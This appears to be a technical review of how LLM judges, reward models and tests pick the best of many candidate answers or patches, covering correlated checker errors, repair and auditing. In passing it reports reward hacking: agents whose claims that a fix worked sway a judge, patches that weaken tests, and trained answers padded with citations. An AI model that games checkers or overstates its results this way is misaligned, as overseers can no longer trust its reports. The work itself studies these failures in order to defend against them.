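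Requiring an answer to meet several criteria at once makes selection harder because it creates more ties. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each checklist into a single all-or-nothing group, all the answers tied in about two thirds of the sets sampled during training. Choosing by score within such a set is random. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four candidates whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge ties them all, the average quality of the pick is 0.74, well below the best candidate's 0.90.

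A good selection rubric therefore needs criteria on which the leading candidates differ. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out that the points assigned to a criterion show how much it should count, but not how well it separates the current answers. In the software study, patches that failed the tests often did well on criteria such as not weakening existing tests. Those criteria guard against cheating but do little to help rank honest attempts.

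Zhang, Wang and colleagues built such rubrics by repeatedly showing a model the two highest-scoring answers to a prompt and asking it for criteria that would tell them apart. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until the model added a criterion that only one of them met, about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. With rubrics written from the prompt alone, the better of two good answers scored higher 40.3% of the time, counting ties as failures. After four rounds with strong answers from a variety of models, that rose to 47.9%.

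That comparison needed no training, so it applies fairly directly to selection. However, the improved rubrics still failed on about half the pairs, and GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and decided which answer was better, which probably inflates the result. In training, the improved rubrics delayed the decline in quality without preventing it.

Hiding or rotating the criteria mainly helps during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that the criteria the model optimises against keep changing. Hiding the criteria also matters if a generator could otherwise read the rubric and write to it, but it doesn't help with a report that meets the criteria by chance, as in the fertiliser example. Scoring the finalists with a second, differently written rubric could catch some of these reports if it covers something the first one missed.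 *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts, and a repaired rubric should be as useful for selection as for training.

Comparing the leading candidates also misses mistakes they all share. If all the top fertiliser reports wrongly divide one total by the other, no criterion that distinguishes them will reveal the error.

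## Which checker selects best from the same candidates?

Kwok and colleagues report solving 86.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench V2 by using their judging method to choose among runs by GPT-5.5. A single run already succeeded 83.1% of the time, so selection added 3.4 points. The result is 4.5 points above Claude Mythos's 82.0%, and the other 1.1 points of that lead came from the generator and the software around it.

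To compare checkers fairly, one has to give them the same pool. Three figures then matter: the success rate of a single attempt, the coverage of the pool, and the success rate of the candidate the checker picks. The share of the gap that a checker closes is

(picked − single) / (coverage − single).

Picking at random closes none of the gap, and a perfect checker closes all of it.

### Many weak checkers, one pool

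In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to every question in several benchmarks, then applied different selectors to the same answers. The benchmarks include GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and MMLU Pro, which tests general knowledge. Their selector, Weaver, combines 33 reward models and language-model judges.

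| Selector | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, no selection | 78.0% | 42.9% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 74.4% |
| One top-ranked reward model | 78.2% | 49.7% | 77.0% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 71.4% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 90.2% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 92.0% |

Averaging ten highly ranked reward models did worse than using the top one on all three benchmarks, and worse than not selecting at all on two of them. Weaver closed about three quarters of the gap on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, while majority voting closed 24% and 12%, respectively.

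Weaver does better than a plain average because it gives more weight to better checkers. It first turns every score into an accept or a reject and drops checkers that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing. It then has to estimate each remaining checker's true accept rate t and false accept rate f without knowing which answers are correct. For this it uses how often the checkers agree. If two checkers make independent mistakes, the probability that both accept an answer is

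p × t₁t₂ + (1 − p) × f₁f₂,

where p is the share of correct answers, which Weaver estimates from a few labelled questions. The actual verdicts show how often each pair agrees, and Weaver looks for the rates that best fit all the pairs together. To score an answer, it starts from the odds p/(1 − p), multiplies them by t/f for every checker that accepts and by (1 − t)/(1 − f) for every checker that rejects, and submits the answer with the highest odds.

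Running 33 checkers on every answer takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy while using a tiny fraction of the computation. They trained and tested it on different questions from the same benchmark, so it might do much worse on a new subject.

High coverage on GPQA can be misleading because the questions are multiple choice. A model that guesses among four options will almost certainly pick the right one at least once in 100 tries. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a coverage of 95.2% on GPQA Diamond, well above the larger model's 81.0%, although its majority vote was right only 30.5% of the time. A large gap between coverage and majority-vote accuracy on such a benchmark is partly a sign that the model's answers vary a lot.

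### Why did the order reverse on GPQA?

Iyengar reanalysed the Weaver team's data and found that choosing the candidate with the highest Weaver score beat the judges on MATH-500. On GPQA, this method was right only about 43% of the time, less often than a single judge call.

That 43% is also far below the 72.1% that Saad-Falcon and colleagues report. Iyengar used 646 GPQA questions, not just the Diamond subset, and the papers name slightly different versions of Llama as the generator. These differences seem unlikely to account for all 29 points. Iyengar doesn't identify a cause for the reversal, but there are several plausible ones.

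Weaver and the judges use different selection rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checker. Weaver submits its top-scoring answer, while the judges only accept or reject answers, so a few wrong answers that look convincing would hurt Weaver much more. Submitting the top scorer can also work better than accepting or rejecting. For software patches scored by a single model, Iyengar found that submitting the highest-scoring of 16 patches solved 4.4 percentage points more issues than using the best of three fixed score thresholds. An issue counted as unsolved if the threshold rejected all its patches.

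Weaver's settings also matter far more on GPQA Diamond than on MATH-500, so a combined score that works well on one benchmark can be badly tuned for another. In one test by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, using a cut-off of 0.5 for every reward model's score gave 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, while choosing the cut-offs with a small labelled set gave 72.7%. The same change raised the MATH-500 result only from 88.1% to 92.4%. Keeping all the checkers, including those with nearly constant verdicts, also gave 52.0% on GPQA Diamond.

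The third possibility is that the checkers share errors, whereas Weaver's formula treats their errors as independent. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and a fifth of all answers are correct. An answer it accepts has a 69% chance of being correct. If the pool also includes an exact copy of that checker, the formula counts the same evidence twice and gives 95% instead. Wrong answers that get high scores from a whole family of similar reward models can reach the top this way. Shared errors also make checkers agree more often, which can lead Weaver to overestimate their accuracy. There is some evidence against this explanation. Extra judge calls helped on GPQA but not on MATH-500, so the judges' errors seem to have been less alike on GPQA, though this may not be true of the reward models' errors.

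### Running the code or reading the attempt

The clearest comparison for software is in *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Their 32-billion-parameter agent made 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 34.4% of the issues, and at least one of the 26 attempts succeeded on 64.4%.

They built two checkers. The first runs tests that a second agent writes after looking at the project. A patch's score is the number of these tests it passes, provided no other patch does better on the project's existing tests. The other checker is a 14-billion-parameter model that reads the issue, the patch and the record of how the agent worked, then estimates the probability that the attempt is correct.

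| Selector | Issues solved | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests | 43.7% | 31% |
| Reading the attempt | 42.8% | 28% |
| Both | 51.0% | 55% |

With each checker alone, results soon levelled off as the number of attempts grew. To combine the checkers, Jain and colleagues kept only the patches that the reading model scored highest, ranked those by the number of tests they passed, and broke ties using the reading model's probability.

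The two checkers failed for different reasons. The tests mostly failed to distinguish between patches. On most issues, fewer than one test in five gave different results for the best-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests passed even on the unfixed code, and many others failed on the developers' own fix. A few passed wrong patches and failed correct ones. The reading model seldom produces ties, but it can be misled by the agent's claims about its own work. In one wrong attempt that it approved, it gave the most attention to passages where the agent said the fix worked and handled the edge cases.

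Jain and colleagues conclude that the reading model relies too much on such commentary, but the record of the agent's work helped on balance. A model that read only the patch solved 37.6% of the issues, 5.2 points fewer than with the record. This isn't surprising, since the record includes the output of commands the agent ran as well as its opinions.

Using the new tests raised the share of issues solved to 51.0%, from 47.4% when the reading model was combined with only the project's existing tests. Skipping the first step, in which the reading model narrows down the candidates, lowered the share to 49.8%, perhaps because more bad patches were then left that harmful tests could rank too highly.

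Iyengar groups R2E-Gym with CodeMonkeys, another system from 2025 that makes many attempts at each software issue and selects among them. The two systems chose from different sets of candidates, so we can't tell from their overall scores which has the better checker.

### Stronger agents and a general-purpose judge

Kwok and colleagues report the largest coverage figure in this area. They pooled the runs of every system on the Terminal-Bench V2 leaderboard and found at least one correct run for 98.9% of the tasks. Their judge, however, chose among five runs by GPT-5.5 rather than the full pool. At least one of those five was correct for 92.1% of the tasks, and the judge picked a correct run for 86.5%. Of the 12.4 points between 86.5% and 98.9%, the judge missed 5.6, and the other 6.8 were out of reach because none of the five runs was correct.

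Pooling many systems almost always gives high coverage. Iyengar found that 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified had between them solved all but 26 of its 500 issues. But the pool also contains far more wrong attempts, in many different styles, so its coverage is a poor guide to how well a judge could select from it.

Tomihari and Ichikawa later ran Kwok and colleagues' method on pools from two open models, with each model judging its own answers. The table shows their results on LiveCodeBench alongside the original ones.

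| Pool | One attempt | Coverage | Judge's pick | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, five runs by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 92.1% | 86.5% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one run by each of three models | 76.1% | 84.4% | 78.2% | 25% |
| LiveCodeBench, five programs by Gemma 4 31B | 83.2% | 88.9% | 87.6% | 77% |
| LiveCodeBench, five programs by Qwen3-32B | 78.1% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 32% |

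On SWE-bench, the judge gained only 1.4 points over always submitting the patch from Claude Opus 4.5, one of the three models, which solved 76.8% by itself. Across all 16 combinations of model and benchmark that Tomihari and Ichikawa tried, the judge's pick beat the first answer in 11, tied in two and lost by less than 0.3 points in three.

Kwok and colleagues also compared ways of organising the judge's comparisons, on a separate pool of 20 runs per Terminal-Bench task. Using a judge mattered much more than the choice of scheme. A single run succeeded 52.6% of the time. Selecting a run with the weakest scheme raised this to 64.6%, and comparing every pair of runs raised it to 67.4%.

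The choice of judge model matters too. Given pairs of one successful and one failed run, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the successful run higher 74.7% of the time with a single reading. GPT-5.5, using whole-number scores, did so 74.9% of the time and tied another 10.9% of the pairs. When Gemini read GPT-5.5's written reasoning before scoring, it scored the successful run higher 80.1% of the time, with no ties. The improvement over Gemini alone came from GPT-5.5's reading of the runs. Gemini's finer scores settled the ties no better than chance in this test, since breaking them at random would also have brought GPT-5.5 alone to about 80%. Kwok and colleagues, who counted every tie as a failure, present the higher figure as a benefit of finer scores.

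### When do two checkers beat one?

Suppose two checkers each accept 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, and the system submits only candidates that both accept. If their mistakes are independent, they jointly accept 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of wrong candidates. If they have exactly the same blind spots, they still accept 10%. Between these extremes, the joint false accept rate is

f² + r × f(1 − f),

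where r is the correlation between their verdicts on wrong candidates.

The second checker also rejects some correct candidates. If the two checkers' false rejections are independent, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of correct candidates pass both. The table assumes that rate and a generator that is right on 5% of tries.

| Checkers | Correct candidates that pass | Wrong candidates that pass | Precision ceiling |
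|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| Two, r = 0 | 81% | 1% | 81% |
| Two, r = 0.1 | 81% | 1.9% | 69% |
| Two, r = 0.5 | 81% | 5.5% | 44% |
| Two, r = 1 | 81% | 10% | 30% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two checkers' errors nearly doubles the number of wrong candidates that get through, compared with independent checkers. If both checkers miss the same wrong candidates, using two is slightly worse than using one, because the second removes some correct candidates but no more wrong ones.

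Adding a second checker generally raises the ceiling only if, among the candidates the first checker accepts, the second accepts a larger share of the correct ones than of the wrong ones. Its accuracy on the whole pool can be misleading. For example, a judge's skill at spotting programs that crash adds nothing after a test suite has already removed them.

Losing correct candidates matters most on hard tasks, where the pool may contain only one. Requiring both checkers to approve lowers that candidate's chance of passing from 90% to 81%. With three correct candidates, the chance that at least one passes falls only from 99.9% to 99.3%. If approval from either checker is enough and their errors are independent, 99% of correct candidates pass, but so do 19% of wrong ones, and the ceiling in this example drops to 22%.

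This helps explain why tests and a model that reads the agent's notes worked so well together in R2E-Gym, while adding more judges didn't improve results on MATH-500. A confident comment in the notes can sway the model, but it doesn't affect whether a test passes. Requiring two approvals can also reject correct patches, which Jain and colleagues partly avoided by ranking patches instead of rejecting any that fail a test. A correct patch that fails a faulty test can still be selected if the other patches do no better.

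### Can repair get past the checker's limits?

No selector can help when every candidate is wrong, so Tomihari and Ichikawa use the judge's objections to write new candidates. In their method, Verify–Repair–Reselect, a model checks each candidate against a list of criteria and notes possible faults. If no candidate scores well, or too many points remain unresolved, the model writes three more: a repaired version of the winner, a repaired version of the runner-up, and a solution with a new approach. The system discards duplicates and any new program that fails to compile or fails a public test. The model then judges the rest against the original winner.

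On LiveCodeBench, Gemma's initial pool had no correct program for 117 of 1,055 problems, and the method solved 18 of those. Qwen's initial pool had none for 215 problems, and the method solved 7. But it also submitted wrong programs for 18 problems where Gemma's initial pool contained a correct one, and for 8 where Qwen's did. Overall, it solved 938 problems with Gemma, the same number as a perfect selector would have solved from the initial pool. With Qwen, it solved one fewer than a perfect selector would have.

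That is 14 more problems for Gemma and 10 more for Qwen than with the judge that chose only from the original programs. Across all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, repair did better than selection alone in nine, equally well in four and worse in three. The paper doesn't establish that the differences are statistically significant.

It is also unclear how much the judge's objections contributed. The models could use up to 8,192 tokens for a repair but only 4,096 for an original program, so some rescues may have come from the higher limit. The experiment had no comparison in which the models wrote three more programs without seeing criticism.

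Repair can add a correct candidate to a pool that had none, so it isn't limited by the original pool's coverage. But the checker can still accept wrong candidates, and repair may increase these false accepts. Suppose a pool has 20 correct programs and 80 wrong ones, and the checker accepts all the correct ones and 8 of the wrong ones. A random pick from the accepted programs is right 71% of the time. The generator then repairs the 72 rejected programs using the checker's feedback. A third become correct, a third still fail the check, and a third remain wrong but now pass, because the repair fixed only the faults the checker can detect. The accepted programs now include 44 correct and 32 wrong ones, so a random pick is right only 58% of the time.

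The same repairs would be very useful on a task where all 100 programs were wrong. Before the repairs, the checker would accept 10 wrong programs, so the chance of success would be zero. After the repairs, 30 of the 70 accepted programs would be correct, which raises the chance to 43%. It therefore makes sense to repair only when the pool looks bad, as Tomihari and Ichikawa do. But their system uses the same model to judge the pool, make the repairs and choose the winner, so a fault the model can't recognise may survive all three steps.

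Repairing candidates is much less risky with a proof checker. If the formal statement is fixed and the kernel is sound, the checker rejects every failed repair, so repairing can only add correct proofs to the accepted candidates.

The system has to check a merged candidate as a new one, as it does with a repaired one. If two programs each have a different bug, a model might combine their sound parts into a correct program that no selector could have found in the original pool. But two changes that each work alone can break each other when combined, so the earlier verdicts don't apply to the merged program. The checker will still miss the same kinds of errors as before.

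## How can selection errors be measured and reduced?

Developers usually measure a checker's accuracy on ordinary candidates, but a selection system submits only the top-ranked ones. In a large pool, these come from the very top of the ranking, so average accuracy over the whole pool mostly reflects candidates that no user will see. The useful measure is how often the selected candidates are correct at the pool size in use.

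A judge's scores can correlate fairly well with reference scores even when the judge is poor at selecting the best answer. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing its top-scored answer captured only 21% of the improvement that a perfect selector would have made over a random pick. Most of the correlation arose because some prompts drew better answers than others and the judge's scores reflected this, which doesn't help to choose between answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and two thirds of pairs of answers had tied scores. Adding a deliberately bad answer to every set raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and the share of the possible improvement captured to 67%, although the judge was no better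 at distinguishing between the original four answers.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were also less accurate at picking one sound run from several flawed ones than at comparing two runs. Some drop is unavoidable, because the judge has to rank the sound run above every flawed one. A judge that ranks 80% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, would rank a sound run above five flawed ones only about a third of the time.

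### Auditing the winners

An audit measures the winners directly:

1. Collect tasks like those the system will face, leaving out any that helped to tune the checker.
2. Generate a pool for each task and pick winners at several pool sizes, using the real system's selection rule and tie-breaking.
3. Have a stronger, independent check assess the winners without access to their scores.
4. Plot the average winning score and the share of correct winners against pool size.

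Suppose a team does this with 200 tasks and gets these results:

| Candidates | Average winning score | Correct winners | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 104 | 52% | 45% to 59% |
| 4 | 7.1 | 132 | 66% | 59% to 72% |
| 16 | 8.3 | 142 | 71% | 64% to 77% |
| 64 | 9.0 | 124 | 62% | 55% to 68% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula. If a share q of n winners is correct and z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

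(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The simpler textbook interval, q ± z√(q(1 − q)/n), can be badly wrong in small samples. If all 50 winners in an audit were correct, it would give exactly 100% with no margin of error, while Wilson's formula would give 93% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared intervals on artificial yes/no data and found that Wilson's and the Bayesian Jeffreys interval did best.

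The intervals for 16 and 64 candidates overlap, but the tasks are the same, so the team can compare the results task by task. Suppose that as the pool grew from 16 to 64, 30 tasks went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. If pool size made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. The team therefore has good evidence that 64 candidates are worse than 16. It has weaker evidence that 16 candidates give 71%, because it chose that size for having the best result. This is the optimizer's curse again, and the team can avoid it by choosing the pool size on one half of the tasks and measuring success on the other.

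Several winners from one task also provide less information than the same number from separate tasks. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play games, accounting for repeated trials under the same conditions widened the uncertainty intervals by a median factor of 4.1.

This audit needs at most 800 labels. If labels cost little, for example because hidden tests supply them, the team can label every candidate instead. Gui and colleagues give a formula that turns one labelled pool into a success rate for every smaller pool size. Rank the K candidates for a task from 1 (lowest score) to K. The best of N drawn at random then has rank j with probability

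C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If a pool has four candidates and only the second-highest is correct, the success rate is 25% for one candidate, 33% for two, 25% for three and zero for four. However many labels the team collects, Gui and colleagues prove, they can't rule out a decline beyond the size of the labelled pool.

The score used to pick a winner can't also measure its quality. Suppose ten candidates are equally good, and the checker scores one of them exactly right but is equally likely to overrate or underrate each of the others, independently. The accurately scored candidate wins only if the other nine are all underrated, which happens in 1 of 512 pools on average. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) makes this calculation for bidders at an auction. Keeping only the changes that appear to help also inflates their measured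 effects. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system one point worse, measured with a normal error that has a standard deviation of one point. When developers keep the change because it appears to help, its measured effect is on average 1.53 points too high, so it looks like a gain of about half a point.

### What counts as an independent check?

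Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that a panel's scores can't reveal an error that all its members share, so adding more judges isn't enough. If every judge gives vague answers an extra point, the scores look exactly as they would if vague answers were a point better. Detecting the error requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a known answer, a hidden test or an expert's opinion. Similarly, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that removing one important rule from a checker changed 10% of its decisions, and that no audit could have detected these changes without the complete rules.

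Audits should also test the checker on outputs as the generator produced them. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes an audit with 1,200 new cases and thresholds fixed in advance, in which the checker wrongly accepted three outputs and wrongly rejected six. But the researchers made these cases by altering outputs. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that developers should measure false accepts on the generator's own mistakes, because a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss those a particular generator tends to make.

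The stronger check can be wrong too. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 checker defects found while building and auditing a set of software tasks. All but one were first blamed on the model. Agreement among candidates was no safe guide either, since on one task four of them gave the same wrong number and the reference turned out to be correct. Someone should therefore read the cases where the two checks disagree before counting them as errors.

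### Signs of trouble

The clearest warning sign is that the winning candidate's score keeps rising while audited success levels off or falls, as happens between 16 and 64 candidates in the example. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the same pattern in training. Over 30 early steps, a legal model's average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

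Selection can make submitted answers longer even though the generator stays the same. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that best-of-N amplifies any trait that is over-represented among the highest-scoring answers. Recording the length, format and wording of the winners at each pool size can reveal such changes and requires no labels. But longer winners are a good sign if correct answers tend to be longer, so the team should compare them with candidates it knows are correct.

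Selected candidates can also become more alike, and an average diversity score can hide this. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026) studied systems that search for molecules over many rounds. In one system, tested with four different language models, the most common type of structure grew to make up 66% to 94% of the selected molecules, depending on the model, while a standard measure of diversity stayed moderate. Counting the most common type would have exposed the problem sooner. Similarity isn't always bad, since correct solutions to an arithmetic problem all reach the same number.

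A second checker that plays no part in selection can also help detect errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the gap between the selecting reward model's score and a held-out model's score as a measure of over-optimisation. However, the gap also grows when selection is working well. In the earlier example, independent, normally distributed errors inflated the winner's score to twice its quality. A second checker with independent errors would score the winners at their true quality on average, so the gap would roughly double from 10 candidates to 1,000 even as the winners improved. A widening gap deserves a closer look, and it becomes a serious warning if the second checker's score levels off or falls. Even if both scores rise, the checkers may share an error.

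### Planning from a labelled pilot

Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a small labelled sample, or pilot, to choose a system's settings before it runs. It estimates how solve rates vary between tasks, how often different generators fail on the same tasks, how often the checker accepts right and wrong candidates, and how often repeated judge calls make the same mistakes. It then uses the success formula to predict the result of every combination of generators, pool sizes, judge calls and thresholds within the budget, and picks the one with the best predicted result.

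Mixing generators helps less when they fail on the same problems. If Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B failed independently on MATH, the best mix would gain about 5 percentage points over a single model. SPLIT predicted a gain of 2.4 points, and the actual gain was 1.6.

Iyengar ran the pilot on half the tasks in each dataset and tested the chosen settings on the other half. In every experiment, some version of SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short of that choice in at least one experiment. "Always use the strongest model" fell about 12 points short on MATH, because small budgets didn't cover even one answer from that model. With the smallest budget, SPLIT drew three answers from a cheaper model and solved 36% of the problems.

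SPLIT can choose well even when its forecasts are poor. On MATH with a simulated checker, the largest error among its forecasts averaged 11 points, but its choices were only 0.54 points below the best. Much of the error was common to all the options, so it didn't change their order.

The results depend on using the right version, though. When choosing a score threshold for software patches, the version that assumed the same checker error rates for every task lost 2.36 points, only slightly less than the 2.62 lost by always using a threshold of 0.5. The version that let error rates vary lost 0.33. Choosing between the two automatically lost 0.56, which is probably the fairest figure for someone who doesn't know in advance which version suits the task. The pilot also needs a fair amount of labelling, since 32 answers to each of 64 MATH problems require 2,048 labels per generator.

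Simpler methods sometimes did better than SPLIT. A power law fitted to early results predicted coverage with an average error of 2.6 points, compared with 3.3 for SPLIT, and also predicted the results of top-score selection more accurately. When every model cost the same per token, always using the strongest one beat SPLIT by half a point.

### When a stricter threshold pays

The software experiment shows why the threshold should depend on the number of attempts. A judge estimated the probability that each patch was correct, and the system submitted a patch only if the estimate passed a threshold. With one attempt per issue, the system solved 32.5% of issues without a threshold but only 25.1% with a threshold of 0.5, because the judge rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt. SPLIT set no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or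 more.

In these figures, an unanswered task and a wrong patch count equally as failures. If a wrong patch does more harm than no patch, a threshold might be worthwhile even with a single attempt, despite the loss of 7.4 points.

The same comparison of costs determines when a person should review a winner. If a missed error costs as much as 20 reviews, reviewing a winner is worthwhile when it has more than a 5% chance of being wrong, assuming the reviewer always finds the error.

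*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) tests three ways of checking equations that a small language model wrote from word problems. A solver can use such equations to find, for example, the cheapest delivery plan. Li and Hai's own checker changes the numbers in a problem and solves it again. A larger budget can't make the best plan worse, so if the result gets worse, the equations must be wrong, provided the checker has correctly identified which number is the budget. The second checker is cruder and flags the equations if an extreme change in a number hardly affects the result. The third is a language-model judge, DeepSeek-V4-flash.

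The generator produced 5,769 usable candidates, and 3,804 of them gave a wrong answer. The figures below for the cruder tester and the judge follow from the rates and costs that Li and Hai report.

| What people review | Reviews | Errors caught | Reviews per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates flagged by Li and Hai's checker | 1,094 | 778 | 1.41 |
| Candidates flagged by the cruder tester | 3,508 | about 2,160 | 1.63 |
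| Candidates flagged by the judge | about 4,370 | about 3,670 | 1.19 |
| Every candidate | 5,769 | 3,804 | 1.52 |

If the loss from a missed error is measured in reviews, the total loss is the number of reviews plus the number of missed errors times the loss per miss. Reviewing the flags from Li and Hai's checker therefore gives a lower total loss than reviewing nothing once a miss is as bad as more than 1.41 reviews. They also report that the cruder tester gives a lower total loss than the checker when a miss is as bad as at least 1.75 reviews.

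But their comparison leaves out the option of reviewing everything, which beats their checker when missing an error is more than 1.54 times as bad as doing a review. Two thirds of the candidates were wrong, so even a random candidate was usually worth reviewing. The cruder tester did worse than random, since only about 61% of the candidates it flagged were wrong. Reviewing the judge's flags was the best option until a miss was about ten times as bad as a review, not counting the cost of running the judge. However, the judge's flags are only opinions, while Li and Hai's checker identifies the number and the rule that the model broke, which makes the error easier to repair.

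Screening is useful in a much wider range of cases when most winners are right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 winners are wrong, and a checker flags half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. People then review 120 winners to catch 25 errors, or 4.8 reviews per error. Screening is the best option if missing an error is as bad as having to do between 4.8 and about 35 more reviews. Above that, it is better to review everything.

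### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop early or cap the pool | Loses correct candidates that would have come later | Accepted candidates can still be wrong |
| Abstain | Some tasks get no answer | Lets through errors that look certain |
| Hold back a checker | It can't help with selection | Misses errors that both checkers share |
| Re-measure after a change of generator | New labels each time | Says little about the next generator |
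| Send winners to people | Reviewers' time | People also miss convincing errors |

Stopping at the first accepted candidate uses the least computation. In simulations using measured solve rates and checker errors from CodeContests, Iyengar found that it solved about as many tasks as generating the full pool, with 5% to 25% less computation. Using the saved computation on unsolved tasks raised the success rate by 0.56 points. The tests in that experiment rarely accepted wrong programs. With a laxer checker, the extra tries would produce more false accepts, as in Bae's simulation. Under top-score selection, the equivalent step is to cap the pool at the size where audited success peaks, or to use pessimistic selection, which relies less on the highest scores.

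Abstaining when confidence is low helps if the system's confidence tracks its accuracy. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) used a panel of judge votes to predict which of two versions would win a product test. The predictions scored 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Answering only when one version led by at least 0.6 of the vote raised the score to 0.29 but left half the cases unanswered. Requiring a unanimous vote left three quarters unanswered and did no better. The researchers tried several cut-offs on the same data, so the gain may be partly luck.

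Some methods set the cut-off so that it guarantees a limit on errors. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses labelled examples to keep the share of tasks that get a wrong answer below a chosen level, as long as new tasks resemble the labelled ones. As the paper points out, a system that never answers also meets this guarantee. A low level can also hide a high error rate among the answers given. If 5% of all tasks get a wrong answer but the system answers only 20% of them, a quarter of its answers are wrong. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first narrows the pool to a few candidates that probably include the best one. It then picks one automatically only if it can keep the error rate low, and otherwise passes the choice on.

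Holding back a checker for audits can make selection less accurate. In Jain and colleagues' software experiment, reserving one of the two checkers would have lowered the share of issues solved by about seven percentage points. The held-back checker also gradually loses its independence if developers keep adjusting the system to improve its scores on that checker.

A checker needs a new audit when the generator changes, even if the checker itself hasn't. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that language-model checkers rejected far fewer wrong answers when the generator was stronger. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. Pilot studies also go out of date as generators change. When Iyengar used small pilots of the oldest systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified to predict the coverage of later ones, every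 forecasting method's predictions were much too low.

Human review makes most sense for winners that are likely to be wrong or would do a lot of harm if they were. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the winners that no checker flagged, to estimate how many errors the checkers miss. That sample has to be fairly large. Li and Hai's checker raised no false alarms on 326 correct models, and even that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 1.2%. By the same formula, finding no errors in 50 unflagged winners would be compatible with an error rate of up to 7%.
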